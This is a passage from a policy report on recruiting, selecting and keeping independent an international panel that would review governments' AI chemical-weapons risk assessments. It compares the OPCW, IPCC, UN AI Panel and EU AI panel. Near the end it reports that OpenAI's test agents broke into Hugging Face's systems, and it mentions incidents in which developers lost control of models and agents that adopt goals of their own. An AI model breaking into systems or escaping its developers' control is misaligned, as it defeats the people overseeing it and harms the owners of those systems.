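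In April 2025, during the discussions behind the report, Müller-Buschbaum told the board that a language model could propose a way to make a specific chemical and automated equipment could then produce it, with no human involved at any stage. Two months later, the subgroup on synthesis was more cautious about new or complicated molecules. It found that the public tools it examined mostly led users to routes already in the scientific literature. Experts still had to judge whether unfamiliar routes would work, and newly designed molecules still needed laboratory tests to confirm their properties. The subgroup thought this testing stage might be a useful place to watch for misuse.

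The two accounts are compatible, since making a known chemical is easier than inventing one. But both date from the first half of 2025, and the subgroup's view of what the tools could not do may well be out of date.

The group made 16 recommendations. In the most direct one on misuse, it advised the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms or someone acquiring toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason. It also advised the OPCW to keep a current list of companies that sell synthesis-planning software, paying special attention to products anyone can use without an identity check, and to warn the companies about the risks. One member of the group, Li, worked for a company in this field. The group also wanted the OPCW to keep monitoring AI, because any single assessment would soon be out of date.

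Seven of the 16 recommendations are about the OPCW's own software, staff and training. They include a secure chatbot and a system for processing the declarations that states submit about their chemical activities. This was part of the group's job, as Arias had asked about opportunities as well as risks, but it meant that the closest existing body to an AI weapons-risk panel spent much of its year on how an inspectorate could use AI.

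The group's terms of reference did not include testing models or judging any government's work. The group did not recommend that states assess the AI systems available in their countries, or that anyone check such assessments. Hotchkiss, who is the board's secretary, and Mousannif describe the analysis as "policy-neutral", with political questions left to the Director-General and the states. In Shanghai one subgroup proposed a permanent AI unit under the SAB, but the final recommendation instead offers a choice of periodic staff assessments, expert meetings and focus groups.

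The members used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to combine contributions from different people into a draft and keep it consistent over several months. That is sensible for a group of busy volunteers, but reviewers handling a government's confidential test questions would need a system that did not share the material with a company. The government might also reasonably ask which model they were using.

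### The UN panel on nuclear war

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also appointed a panel in July 2025, choosing 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war. The General Assembly had created the panel in December 2024 and left the appointments to him. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against creating the panel.

Three nuclear-armed states opposed the panel but could not stop the appointment of its members. If the members had needed unanimous approval, there would have been no panel. Appointment by one official is hard to obstruct once a majority of states has authorised it.

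Appointing a panel over a government's objections works for nuclear war because the panel can rely largely on published science about fire, smoke, radiation and food supplies. It can finish its report even if the French government objects. A panel reviewing weapons-risk assessments could be appointed the same way, but it would then have to ask the objecting government for evidence.

### Relying on one official

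The main arguments for appointment by the head of a secretariat are that it is quick and produces a team with complementary skills. The AI group began work less than six months after Arias announced it, and its report came out 20 months after the announcement. By contrast, negotiators on the bioweapons treaty have yet to seat anyone after four years.

The comparison makes the OPCW look somewhat better than it should. Arias could move quickly because he already had a secretariat, a board and a set of rules, and states had needed a decade to get from the French proposal to the terms of reference. States setting up a new review panel would first have to go through some version of that argument, unless an existing organisation took the panel on.

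The evidence for complementary skills is better. Arias set the group's questions, and the members divided themselves into four subgroups that matched their expertise and covered all six technical areas in the mandate. If 15 governments had each chosen one member, the panel's skills would have matched the questions only by luck. But one official and a small board may draw on a narrow circle of people. At least three of the 14 guest speakers worked for the same company or university as a member of the group. Specialists may simply find each other this way, but an outsider could not tell whether that explains the overlap.

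The drawback is that a great deal depends on the Director-General, who chooses the members, sets a working group's question and deadline, decides whether observers may attend, and must approve formal communication with outsiders. The Director-General also receives the members' disclosures of possible bias and can dismiss them for just cause. A cautious Director-General could avoid an awkward conclusion by setting a different question, without editing the report.

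There are some checks on the Director-General's power over the board. The board elects its own chair and can record minority views if it fails to agree. A working group's report must go into the board's annual report unchanged, so the Director-General cannot rewrite it. The member states also choose the Director-General, and in November 2025 they picked Sabrina Dallafior of Switzerland for a four-year term starting in July 2026 (*OPCW Names New Director-General*, Arms Control Today, 2026). Because seats on the board last three years, every seat will come up for appointment or renewal during her term. A state that loses the contest over the Director-General could therefore lose its influence over the whole board.

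States would find this harder to accept for a review panel, because the head of the OPCW does more than seek scientific advice. When Dallafior was selected, she promised, as the job requires, to investigate all credible allegations of chemical weapons use and to "denounce all confirmed cases". A government that her organisation had accused of using chemical weapons would then have to let her choose the people who judged its AI assessment, and give those people its test questions. Giving the appointments to an official with no role in investigations would avoid this particular problem, but states would first have to agree on that official.

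## Open calls and selection by scientists: the IPCC and the UN panel on AI

Before each assessment of climate science, the IPCC asks governments and observer organisations to nominate authors, and a Bureau elected by governments chooses among the nominees. People often describe this as an open call, but scientists cannot apply directly. The IPCC tells interested experts to send a completed form and a CV of up to four pages to their "focal point", the office that links their government to the IPCC. The Bureau can consider them only if the focal point or an observer organisation nominates them.

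Two newer bodies, the UN AI Panel and a 60-member panel that advises the EU on AI, held open calls in which people could nominate themselves, but officials still chose the members in private.

### How the IPCC chooses its authors

The IPCC's members are states, which elect its Bureau under the rules in IPCC (2023). The rules use the six regions of the World Meteorological Organization rather than the UN's five regional groups. Each of the IPCC's three working groups has its own bureau, led by co-chairs. Bureau members may bring a representative of their government to Bureau meetings.

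Under the IPCC's procedures (IPCC, 2013), governments, observer organisations and the bureaux identify experts for each part of a planned report, and the secretariat keeps lists of their names, which every member state can see. The working group's bureau selects authors from these lists, but it can add "other experts as appropriate, known through their publications and works". Each team should cover the range of scientific views, mix newcomers with people who have worked on earlier reports, balance men and women, and include at least one, and normally two or more, experts from developing countries. The bureau then reports to the member states on how it chose the authors and how far it met these aims. The states give general guidance and can review the process, but the procedures do not provide for a vote on individual names.

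The bureau can invite a specialist whom nobody nominated, so it has more freedom than the OPCW's Director-General has in choosing members of the Scientific Advisory Board.

For the seventh assessment, which should finish in late 2029, the IPCC had 3,771 nominees and appointed 664 of them, or about 18 per cent, from 111 countries. The IPCC's *Report by Working Group III* (2025) describes the selection for that group, which covers ways of limiting climate change. During the call for nominations, from 7 March to 17 April 2025, bureau members supported webinars for regions such as Central Africa and the Pacific islands to encourage more nominations, and 1,211 names came in.

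Staff sorted the nominees by expertise, using keywords the bureau had agreed on. Bureau members then spent almost six weeks ranking the nominees independently. For each chapter, they looked for one coordinating lead author, four lead authors and one review editor, who checks that the authors deal properly with reviewers' comments. They discussed the coordinating lead authors online in early June and the lead authors later that month. Finally, they met in Geneva for three days and chose 222 people for 15 chapters.

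A review panel could copy most of this. Ranking the candidates independently before any discussion is especially worthwhile because it stops the most senior person from setting everyone else's opinion.

The 222 people chosen were a similar mix to the 1,211 nominated. Newcomers to the IPCC made up 56 per cent of the nominees and about 60 per cent of those chosen, while women made up 37 per cent and about 40 per cent respectively. The share from developing countries and economies in transition was also nearly the same in both groups. On these measures, the make-up of the teams depended more on the nominations than on the bureau's choices among them.

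### Who gets nominated

*The Order of Scientific Assessment*, a book chapter that draws on interviews with IPCC participants, is the most useful research on this stage. It cites an IPCC survey about the fourth assessment, published in 2007. Among the focal points that replied, half of those from developing countries and economies in transition had nominated nobody, while more than 90 per cent of those from developed countries had nominated someone. Only 38 of 194 member countries answered, and they were probably the more interested ones, so nomination rates across all members may well have been lower.

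The UN's roster of weapons investigators has the same gap. But the IPCC research suggests that governments may not know who their experts are. Scientists from developing countries complained that their governments' focal points either did not know the relevant researchers or put politics ahead of qualifications.

Britain's well-organised and nearly open call for nominees did not by itself produce much variety in where its IPCC authors worked. For the fifth assessment, 154 people answered the government's call. A small panel of experts reviewed the applications, and the government forwarded all of them. Of the 63 people who became authors, 32 came from five institutions: the Met Office's Hadley Centre and the universities of Exeter, Oxford, Cambridge and East Anglia. Some concentration is to be expected, since these are strong centres of climate research.

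The way selectors measure expertise adds to this. IPCC staff have used citation counts and scores such as the h-index (a researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each). These measures favour researchers who publish in well-known English-language journals. In 2003, English-speaking countries published 66 per cent of the journals in one leading science index and 85 per cent of those in its social science counterpart. The bureaux have tried to correct for this bias by adjusting the measures to regional conditions. In the fifth assessment, one working group also asked respected scientists about young candidates its bureau did not know.

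Citation scores would work even less well for a panel on AI weapons risks, because many defence chemists and government testers publish little. The selectors would instead have to ask what tests a candidate has run and talk to people who have seen the work. That takes longer than looking up a number, and it gives more influence to people the selectors know.

### When a government stops nominating

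The US State Department had nominated American experts to the IPCC under every previous administration, but in February 2025 it stopped nominating them and supporting their travel, according to AGU's *USAA-IPCC Calls for Experts*. AGU is a large American association of earth and space scientists.

In March, ten American universities and research institutions formed the US Academic Alliance for the IPCC, hosted by AGU. All ten already had observer status at the IPCC, which allowed them to nominate researchers. Axios' *Universities team up to get U.S. scientists into IPCC* (2025) reported that the alliance formed soon after Washington decided not to send State Department officials to an IPCC plenary. AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* explained that researchers could put themselves forward through the alliance's online portal. In April the alliance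 submitted 284 names (a later statement gives 282).

The IPCC chose 46 American researchers for its three main reports, more than from any other country, according to Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. Pamela McElwee, a Rutgers University professor who helped to coordinate the nominations, said this was as many as in the previous cycle. The cycle before that had 210, so most of the fall happened while the State Department was still nominating researchers. AGU counted more than 70 people in January 2026, but its count includes committee members and foreigners working in the United States.

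That month the US government announced that it intended to leave the IPCC altogether, and the alliance said the authors would carry on. The administration had earlier fired Katherine Calvin as NASA's chief scientist, but she remained co-chair of Working Group III. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, told reporters that he saw "no route to her leaving that role".

The second nomination route allows experts to be nominated even if their government is unwilling to take part. Without it, the US government could have kept American scientists out of the assessment by not nominating any. The route may also be the only way in for a scientist whose focal point never replies. Scientists in other countries use it too. Future Earth, an international research network, lists the authors who joined the current assessment through its nominations. PreventionWeb's *Call for nominations* carried a notice from another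 organisation, which collected names until 10 April and then passed them to the IPCC.

Governments still have some control over nominations from observer organisations, because the member states decide which organisations become observers. The founders of a review panel could therefore admit only organisations they trusted to nominate the right people. The work also needs funding. AGU and the alliance raised money for American authors' travel, and Working Group III had to rebuild part of its support staff in other countries after a contract with a US government programme ended. In October 2026 Skea suspended an IPCC plenary because the states could not agree on a timetable for the reports or on the 2027 budget, so the authors already selected do not know when their work will be due.

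Weapons risks pose a further difficulty, because a chemist at an American weapons laboratory would almost certainly need government permission to join a foreign review, while a climate scientist at Princeton needs none to assess published papers. Observer organisations could supply a panel with Americans from universities and non-profit testing groups, who would be very useful, but could not supply weapons laboratory scientists without that permission.

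### The UN AI Panel's open call

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, sets the rules for the UN AI Panel. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and recommend 40 people for it to appoint.

The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) ran from 25 September to 31 October and asked applicants to complete an online form and email a CV of no more than three pages. Applications had to be in English, and employees of the UN system could not apply. Candidates did not need a government's endorsement, though states could also nominate people. The work was unpaid, and every candidate had to disclose any conflicts of interest.

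More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel on AI, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Secretary-General António Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them all in one vote eight days later. About one applicant in 65 got a seat, whereas the IPCC selected more than one nominee in six.

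At the IPCC, elected scientists choose the authors. The UN has named the offices that reviewed applications for its AI panel but apparently not the individual reviewers, so it is unclear how many of them were scientists. At 20 minutes per application, one person would need about 870 hours, or five months of full-time work, to read them all once. Governments with small missions in New York could hardly have repeated the review in the eight days between the announcement and the vote.

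An open call may reduce the power of governments mainly by giving more to the secretariat. Some governments had wanted to avoid that. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026) that governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support, because its agencies compete with one another for money and mandates. He adds that they were also unwilling to leave the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. But that office, the ITU and UNESCO reviewed the candidates and now provide the panel's secretariat, as Guterres said in the *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*.

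### How the rules changed in the drafts

Negotiators changed their minds at least twice about how much weight to give a government's nomination and whether to limit the number of members from one country. The table compares two drafts from the summer of 2025 with the final resolution.

| | June draft | July draft | Final resolution, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominations by states | "Due consideration" to these and to other nominations | Not mentioned | "Due consideration" to these; other nominations not mentioned |
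| Most members of one nationality | 2 | No limit | 2 |
| Most members from one employer or institution | No limit | 2 | 2 |
| Candidates from countries at different levels of technological development | Not mentioned | To be taken into account | To be taken into account |

The UN General Assembly's June draft gave state nominations the same standing as nominations from anyone else. The July draft dropped state nominations and replaced the limit on nationality with one on affiliation. Choosing 20 Americans from ten universities would then have met the only numerical limit, though the general requirement of geographical balance would presumably have prevented it. The final resolution restored the nationality limit, kept the affiliation limit and mentioned only nominations by states.

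The Council on Foreign Relations article gives one side's account of the disagreement behind this. Developing countries wanted more say in nominating experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration. The Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, also told the Assembly in June 2026 that independence had been contentious, according to a machine-made transcript from UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). But she was referring to Oweke's account, so her remark is hardly separate confirmation.

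The drafts do not show who proposed which words. The July draft looks like the developed countries' version and the August text like a compromise, but both sides could have supported a nationality limit because it restrains both the United States and China, which each ended up with two members.

The Secretary-General must give government nominees "due consideration" but does not have to choose them. The UN has not published how many of the 40 members had a government's support, but at least one apparently did. Ukraine's delegate referred to the Russian member as the expert "nominated by the Russian Federation", according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The weight given to a government's support may have varied widely from case to case.

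An Oxford white paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), responded to the first draft of March 2025 by proposing another way to give governments a role, through a council of 40 member states alongside a committee of experts. A council might give states less reason to seek influence through the experts, but states might also use it to obstruct the experts, as the IPCC's trouble over its timetable and budget suggests. The final resolution has no council, and the panel instead briefs the whole Assembly up to twice a year. States would probably demand a council more strongly if a panel judged their own assessments, because they would have more to lose.

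### What the mandate leaves out

The resolution excludes AI for military purposes from the panel's mandate. When a journalist asked Guterres at the February press conference about the use of AI in war zones such as Gaza, he said the "weaponization of AI" was a major concern. He also said he hoped the panel would clarify what was happening, which is hard to reconcile with the exclusion.

The exclusion may not cover everything a review panel would look at. A lone poisoner who gets help from a chatbot is a criminal matter, so the UN panel could perhaps summarise research on such cases, but it could not examine whether AI helps an army develop a nerve agent. A panel on AI weapons risks would need to consider both, since they involve the same model and often the same test questions.

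The exclusion also limits what the UN's experience can teach about recruitment. The open call listed dozens of fields, including robotics, language, agriculture, and AI safety, security and risk assessment, but it did not mention chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the UN chose the 40 members for their globally recognised expertise in AI, and that geography and gender also played a part (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*). The 2,600 applications are good evidence that AI experts will answer a public call, but they don't show whether weapons specialists would do so or whether their employers would let them.

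### The EU's scientific panel

The EU set up its panel under the AI Act, its main law on AI. The 60 members advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the law's rules for general-purpose AI models. Their work is closer to a weapons-risk review than the UN panel's is, because they can warn the office about a particular model. But they deal with companies' models and do not judge governments' assessments.

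The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) was open from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and required a CV, a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests. A statement from a public authority vouching for the applicant's expertise was optional, so a government could support a candidate but could not stop anyone from applying.

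Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, and proven expertise in at least one of eight areas. These included model evaluation, such as uplift studies; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; and the use of AI in cyberattacks. A panel on AI weapons risks would look for very similar qualifications, so a future call could reuse much of the wording.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the Commission to appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the wider European Economic Area. At least four fifths of the panel's members must come from these 30 countries. The minimum of one applies only if a country has a suitable applicant and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs.

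The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists members from all 27 EU countries, Iceland and Norway. Liechtenstein has none, presumably because no suitable candidate applied. Seven countries have the maximum of three. Eleven members come from outside these 30 countries, one fewer than the rules allow, including two Americans and one Chinese member. At least two of the 11, Cassidy Nelson of Australia and Jassi Pannu of Canada, are known for their work on biosecurity, so admitting outsiders seems to have helped the panel find rare expertise.

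Giving each country at least one member used up 29 of the 60 seats on the EU's panel. With 193 countries, the same rule would produce a panel too big to function. The EU reduces the problem by giving each task to a small team. The Commission, in consultation with the chair, may appoint one member to lead the work and two to contribute. A global panel could also have a broad membership and assign three suitable members to read a particular assessment, but then the choice of those three would matter more to the country under review than who else was on the panel.

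Yoshua Bengio is also on the list. The British government chose him to chair the International AI Safety Report, and the UN and the EU each selected him after open calls. This is not very surprising, since he is one of the world's best-known AI scientists, but it means three bodies chosen through separate procedures may not give independent opinions.

### The power to alert regulators

The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the law's conditions for "systemic risk". *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that a model is presumed to meet those conditions if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. An alert needs a simple majority, which is 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled. It must name a contact at the company and give the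 panel's facts and reasons for suspecting the model.

The AI Office then has two weeks from when the information is complete to deal with the alert. It can start using the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or require the company to act. It can also close the alert without acting.

A third of the members can authorise a colleague to ask for information that only the company has. The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it approves the request, only the member leading the task and the other contributors see the material, and the AI Office can still refuse access if it expects a security problem. Governments might accept a similar arrangement for their test questions, because showing them to three named people is less risky than showing them to 60. They would be less likely to let a foreign official decide what they had to hand over.

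Majority voting also prevents any single member from blocking an alert, so a government would gain little by placing one loyal expert on the panel.

The panel started late. According to Bertuzzi's *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025), the Commission expected in July 2025 to rely on the panel's alerts for a year, from August 2025 until its own full powers over AI models began in August 2026. But it announced the members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel had no members to send alerts for ten of those 12 months. By October the panel could respond to events, and it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models.

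### Open to apply, closed to inspection

An open call allows anyone to apply, but it does not disclose the reasons for selection. The table compares what the three bodies have made public.

| | IPCC, seventh assessment | UN AI Panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put a name forward | Governments, observer organisations, bureaux | Anyone, including the candidate | The candidate |
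| Who draws up the list | Working group bureaux | Secretary-General, after review by three UN bodies | European Commission |
| Candidates | 3,771 | More than 2,600 | Number not given |
| People chosen | 664 | 40 | 60 |
| From opening of call to publication of names | 5 months | 4 months | 11 months |
| Selection criteria | Published | Published | Published |
| Candidates' scores | Not published | Not published | Not published |
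| Reasons for individual choices | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Reserve list | None in the rules | None published | Exists, but apparently not published |

None of the three has published scores or explained why it preferred one candidate to another. The IPCC discloses the most about how it selects. All member states can see the lists of nominees, and Working Group III published its timetable and compared the make-up of the nominees with that of the people it chose. The EU discloses the most about the people selected. It must publish members' CVs and declarations of interests, and has put their biographies and declarations online.

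The EU also keeps a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat. If the Commission dismisses a member, it can take a replacement from the list without a new call. The UN resolution has no rule for replacing a member who leaves.

The United States complained about this lack of openness when the Assembly voted on the UN panel. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, said the Trump administration was concerned about "the non-transparent way" the panel was chosen (AP, 2026). The UN says that an open call drew more than 2,600 candidates and that three UN bodies independently reviewed them on merit. In *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres named the three bodies but gave no details of how they had compared the candidates.

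The UN's answer covers who could apply and who read the applications, but not how the UN chose 40 people from 2,600 candidates. The UN says it assessed everyone's expertise, then considered disciplines, geography, gender, countries' levels of development and states' nominations. An American computer scientist who was not selected cannot know whether the reviewers found 40 better people or whether two other Americans had already filled the quota. The UN contacted only the candidates it was considering, so most of the others probably never heard back. The American complaint seems fair on the narrow point of how the UN made its final choices.

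The complaint about the selection was probably not the main reason for the American vote. Lovelace also called the panel "a significant overreach" and rejected any UN role in governing AI, so publishing a full set of scores would hardly have persuaded the United States. Other governments had no such objection, and a better account of the selection would have helped them judge the complaint.

Good people may not apply if a low score could become public, and a published list of weapons specialists would interest people seeking weapons. Instead of publishing everything, a review panel could publish its scoring method and totals, and show member states the full list of candidates in confidence, with a short reason for each person on the final list. The IPCC already shares its nominees' names with 195 governments. That would be a wide audience for a list of weapons specialists, and some candidates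 might reasonably prefer that their own government did not know they had applied.

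## Independence from governments and companies

An independent member is free from instruction, meaning nobody can tell them what to conclude, and free from bias, meaning no job, money or relationship gives them a reason to prefer one conclusion. A member can meet one condition and fail the other. A retired chemist with shares in an AI company takes orders from nobody, but would lose money if the company's model turned out to be dangerous. A civil servant with no stake in the result may still have a minister who tells her how to vote.

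The personal-capacity rule covers only instructions. Members of the UN AI Panel promise in writing "not to seek or accept instructions" from any government or other outside source, using the declaration in the United Nations' *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials* (2002). CGTN (2026) reported that Guterres, when announcing the 40 names, said members would serve in a personal capacity and be independent of any government, company or institution. Members cannot all be literally independent of companies, because several kept their company jobs, even though they promised not to take instructions from their employers while on the panel.

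The same regulations separately bar members from helping to manage a business, or holding a financial interest in one, if the business could benefit from their position at the UN. A member who does either must give up the financial interest or stand aside from the matter. The rule is narrower than a general ban on bias, since it may not cover an ordinary salary or ties to a government, which is not obviously a business.

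### Three hard cases

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board already admits serving military chemists. Suppose an army chemist joins a review panel and promises to take no instructions. The army still decides her promotions and next posting. If the panel reviews her own country's assessment, she may be judging tests her colleagues ran. If it reviews a rival country's assessment, she will learn how that country tests for weapons risks, which her employer would want to know. The UN forbids its experts to pass unpublished information to any government, and the OPCW has secrecy agreements, but it would be hard to tell whether she later used what she had learned.

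Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member of the UN AI Panel, is a managing director at Sberbank, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page. The Russian state owns a majority of the bank, which develops AI models. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN's rule on business interests would apply if a finding could benefit Sberbank, but it would be much harder to apply to a finding that embarrassed the Russian government without affecting the bank.

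State employment alone is a poor test of independence. Jian Wang directs Zhejiang Lab, a research institute backed by a Chinese provincial government. Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Yutaka Matsuo, a professor in Tokyo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. A rule against anyone with a public employer or a government advisory post would exclude all three, along with most professors at state universities. A more useful test would be whether a government could punish the member for an unwelcome verdict. A tenured professor would probably risk less by giving such a verdict than a bank executive would.

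A researcher has the clearest conflict of interest when the panel is reviewing her own employer's model. If a government has concluded that the model adds little danger, she has good reason to want the panel to agree. Selling any shares she owns would not remove the conflict, because she would still work for the company and her colleagues built the model. Her employer may also have some control over what she says. The Council on Foreign Relations article on the UN panel notes that some large American technology companies have faced accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research. A researcher at a rival company has the opposite conflict, since a finding that the model is dangerous might win her employer customers.

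### Who sees a disclosure, and who can act on it

Rules on conflicts of interest mostly rely on members to report their own ties. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe conflict-of-interest practices at the IPCC, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the EU. The table compares these with practices at the OPCW and the two newer AI panels.

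| Body | When members disclose | Who sees the disclosure | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | As soon as an activity could affect their impartiality | The Director-General, who tells the other board members | The Director-General |
| UN AI Panel | With their application, then continuously | The UN; nothing published by July 2026 | The Secretary-General |
| IPCC | Individually, in confidence | A standing committee | The committee reviews it |
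| WHO expert groups | Before meetings and reports | The public | The WHO secretariat |
| European Medicines Agency | Individually, on a standard form | The public, through a searchable database | The agency |
| EU scientific panel on AI | With their application | The public, for those appointed | The European Commission |

Under the OPCW's rules, board members hear what the others have disclosed, and anyone who knows of a colleague's tie that could affect impartiality must report it to the Director-General. But the rules provide for sharing disclosures only with the board, so the 12 members of the AI working group who did not sit on the board had no right to hear about one another's ties.

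The Director-General also has few options for handling a conflict of interest. Short of dismissal, he or she can only ask a member to give up the outside activity or to stop taking part in the board's work altogether. The rules do not provide for standing aside from a single question. An army chemist could hardly leave the army over one question, so the Director-General would have to tolerate the conflict or lose the chemist. This may be good enough for an advisory board, but a review panel would need an intermediate option, such as standing aside from a single question.

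Under the UN General Assembly resolution, members must continue to disclose their interests after appointment. The Secretary-General can also ask for a confidential financial statement, and decides whether a conflict exists after consulting whoever appointed the member. The General Assembly appointed these members, and it seems unlikely that anyone would consult 193 governments about one person's shares. The Secretary-General recommends the members, judges their conflicts and oversees the secretariat, whose staff also raise the panel's money.

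A committee like the IPCC's would at least mean that the judgement was not left to one official. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the IPCC's member states also decide on its conflict-of-interest policy in plenary. The resolution on the UN panel, by contrast, did not settle who would write the panel's rules of procedure.

Publishing members' declarations of interests allows outsiders to spot ties that a member left out. This works for drug regulation, but for weapons specialists it has the same security drawback as publishing a list of candidates. A review panel could publish a shorter version and show the full declarations in confidence to the state under review, which has the strongest motive to look for omissions.

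### What is known about the UN panel's ties

According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, four of the UN AI Panel's 40 members hold their main posts at large American technology companies. United Nations profiles identify them as Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta; and Silvio Savarese, chief scientist at Salesforce and a Stanford professor. Other members, such as Román Orús of Multiverse Computing and Awa Bousso Dramé of CoastGIS, founded or run smaller firms. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, but his profile does not mention whether he still has a stake in the company.

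These ties became more important in September 2026, when the panel moved from surveying AI in general to examining a specific incident. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with it. It is unclear whether any of the four members stood aside.

The panel criticised OpenAI. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and reports a more serious concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. This criticism is only weak evidence that the panel is independent of industry, because no member's profile lists a post at OpenAI, and an employee of a competitor might be happy to see it criticised.

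The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder, for money and other support. In July, Tucker and colleagues objected that the report does not state the amounts or conditions of this support and that the panel had not published its members' declarations of interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They also noticed that the report's emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some prominent members. This could reflect bias, or experts' tendency to write about what they know best.

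The critics had ties of their own, which they and their publisher disclosed. One critic, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network. The field is so small that a rule against all ties would leave very few people to serve on a panel or criticise one.

Four days after the panel's brief on OpenAI, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such donors have a reason to care what the panel writes, but the ties do not show that a donor asked for anything or that a member changed any text.

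The wording of the preliminary report is weaker evidence still. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems, and so obscures their responsibility. Salvaggio attributed this to an apparent attempt at neutrality, though companies might well like such a definition, and found the same drift in policy definitions going back to 2019.

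In its published response to such concerns, the UN points to the members' duty to disclose and says it does not review or approve the panel's findings. According to Ahmed, it had also acknowledged "conflicts" of interest by September. A disclosure rule is meant to bring conflicts to light, so this acknowledgement is less damaging than it may sound. Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed the declarations before nominating the candidates and agreed on remedies where necessary, including standing aside.

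That would be a reasonable system, but the UN has apparently not published which members agreed to recuse themselves from which matters, so outsiders have to take it on trust, which they may not do. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a panel's report however competent the panel is.

Kahl is mainly concerned with Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. LawZero, a non-profit Bengio founded, received a grant of up to £697,756 from the Alignment Project, a research fund of the UK AI Security Institute. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. The British government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about what board members had declared or when they had stood aside. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions, not as allegations against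 Bengio.

All of this may be proper. But if Bengio joined a review panel that examined a British assessment based on the institute's tests, he would be judging the work of an organisation that funds his own. A check when he was appointed might miss this, since the grant could come later or seem irrelevant at the time. The panel would have to check its members' ties again for each assessment.

### Barring company staff

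The European Union (2025) decided that the experts on its scientific panel on AI should be independent from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, had argued for a strict approach in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*. It warned that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics, that the Commission could not "actively manage" the resulting conflicts, and that companies would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. A government could not easily take a panel reviewing AI weapons risks to court, but it could dismiss an unwelcome finding by pointing to one member's employer.

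Many of the people who have tested the strongest models work for the companies that built them. They know how much effort it takes to bring out a model's full capabilities, and some have worked with models that nobody outside the company has seen. Without such people, a panel might accept a weak test because none of its members had run a better one. But if they serve on the panel, the company under review has its own employees helping to decide the verdict.

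The EU filled 60 seats under its exclusion rule, so such a rule does not make recruitment impossible. But the EU panel can ask the AI Office to obtain information that only a company has. A review panel that could not do this would depend more on what its members already knew.

Excluding current staff leaves many ties in place. A former employee may still own shares, and a professor may rely on a company for computing power. A non-profit that takes no money from a company still needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

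### Standing aside, caps and witnesses

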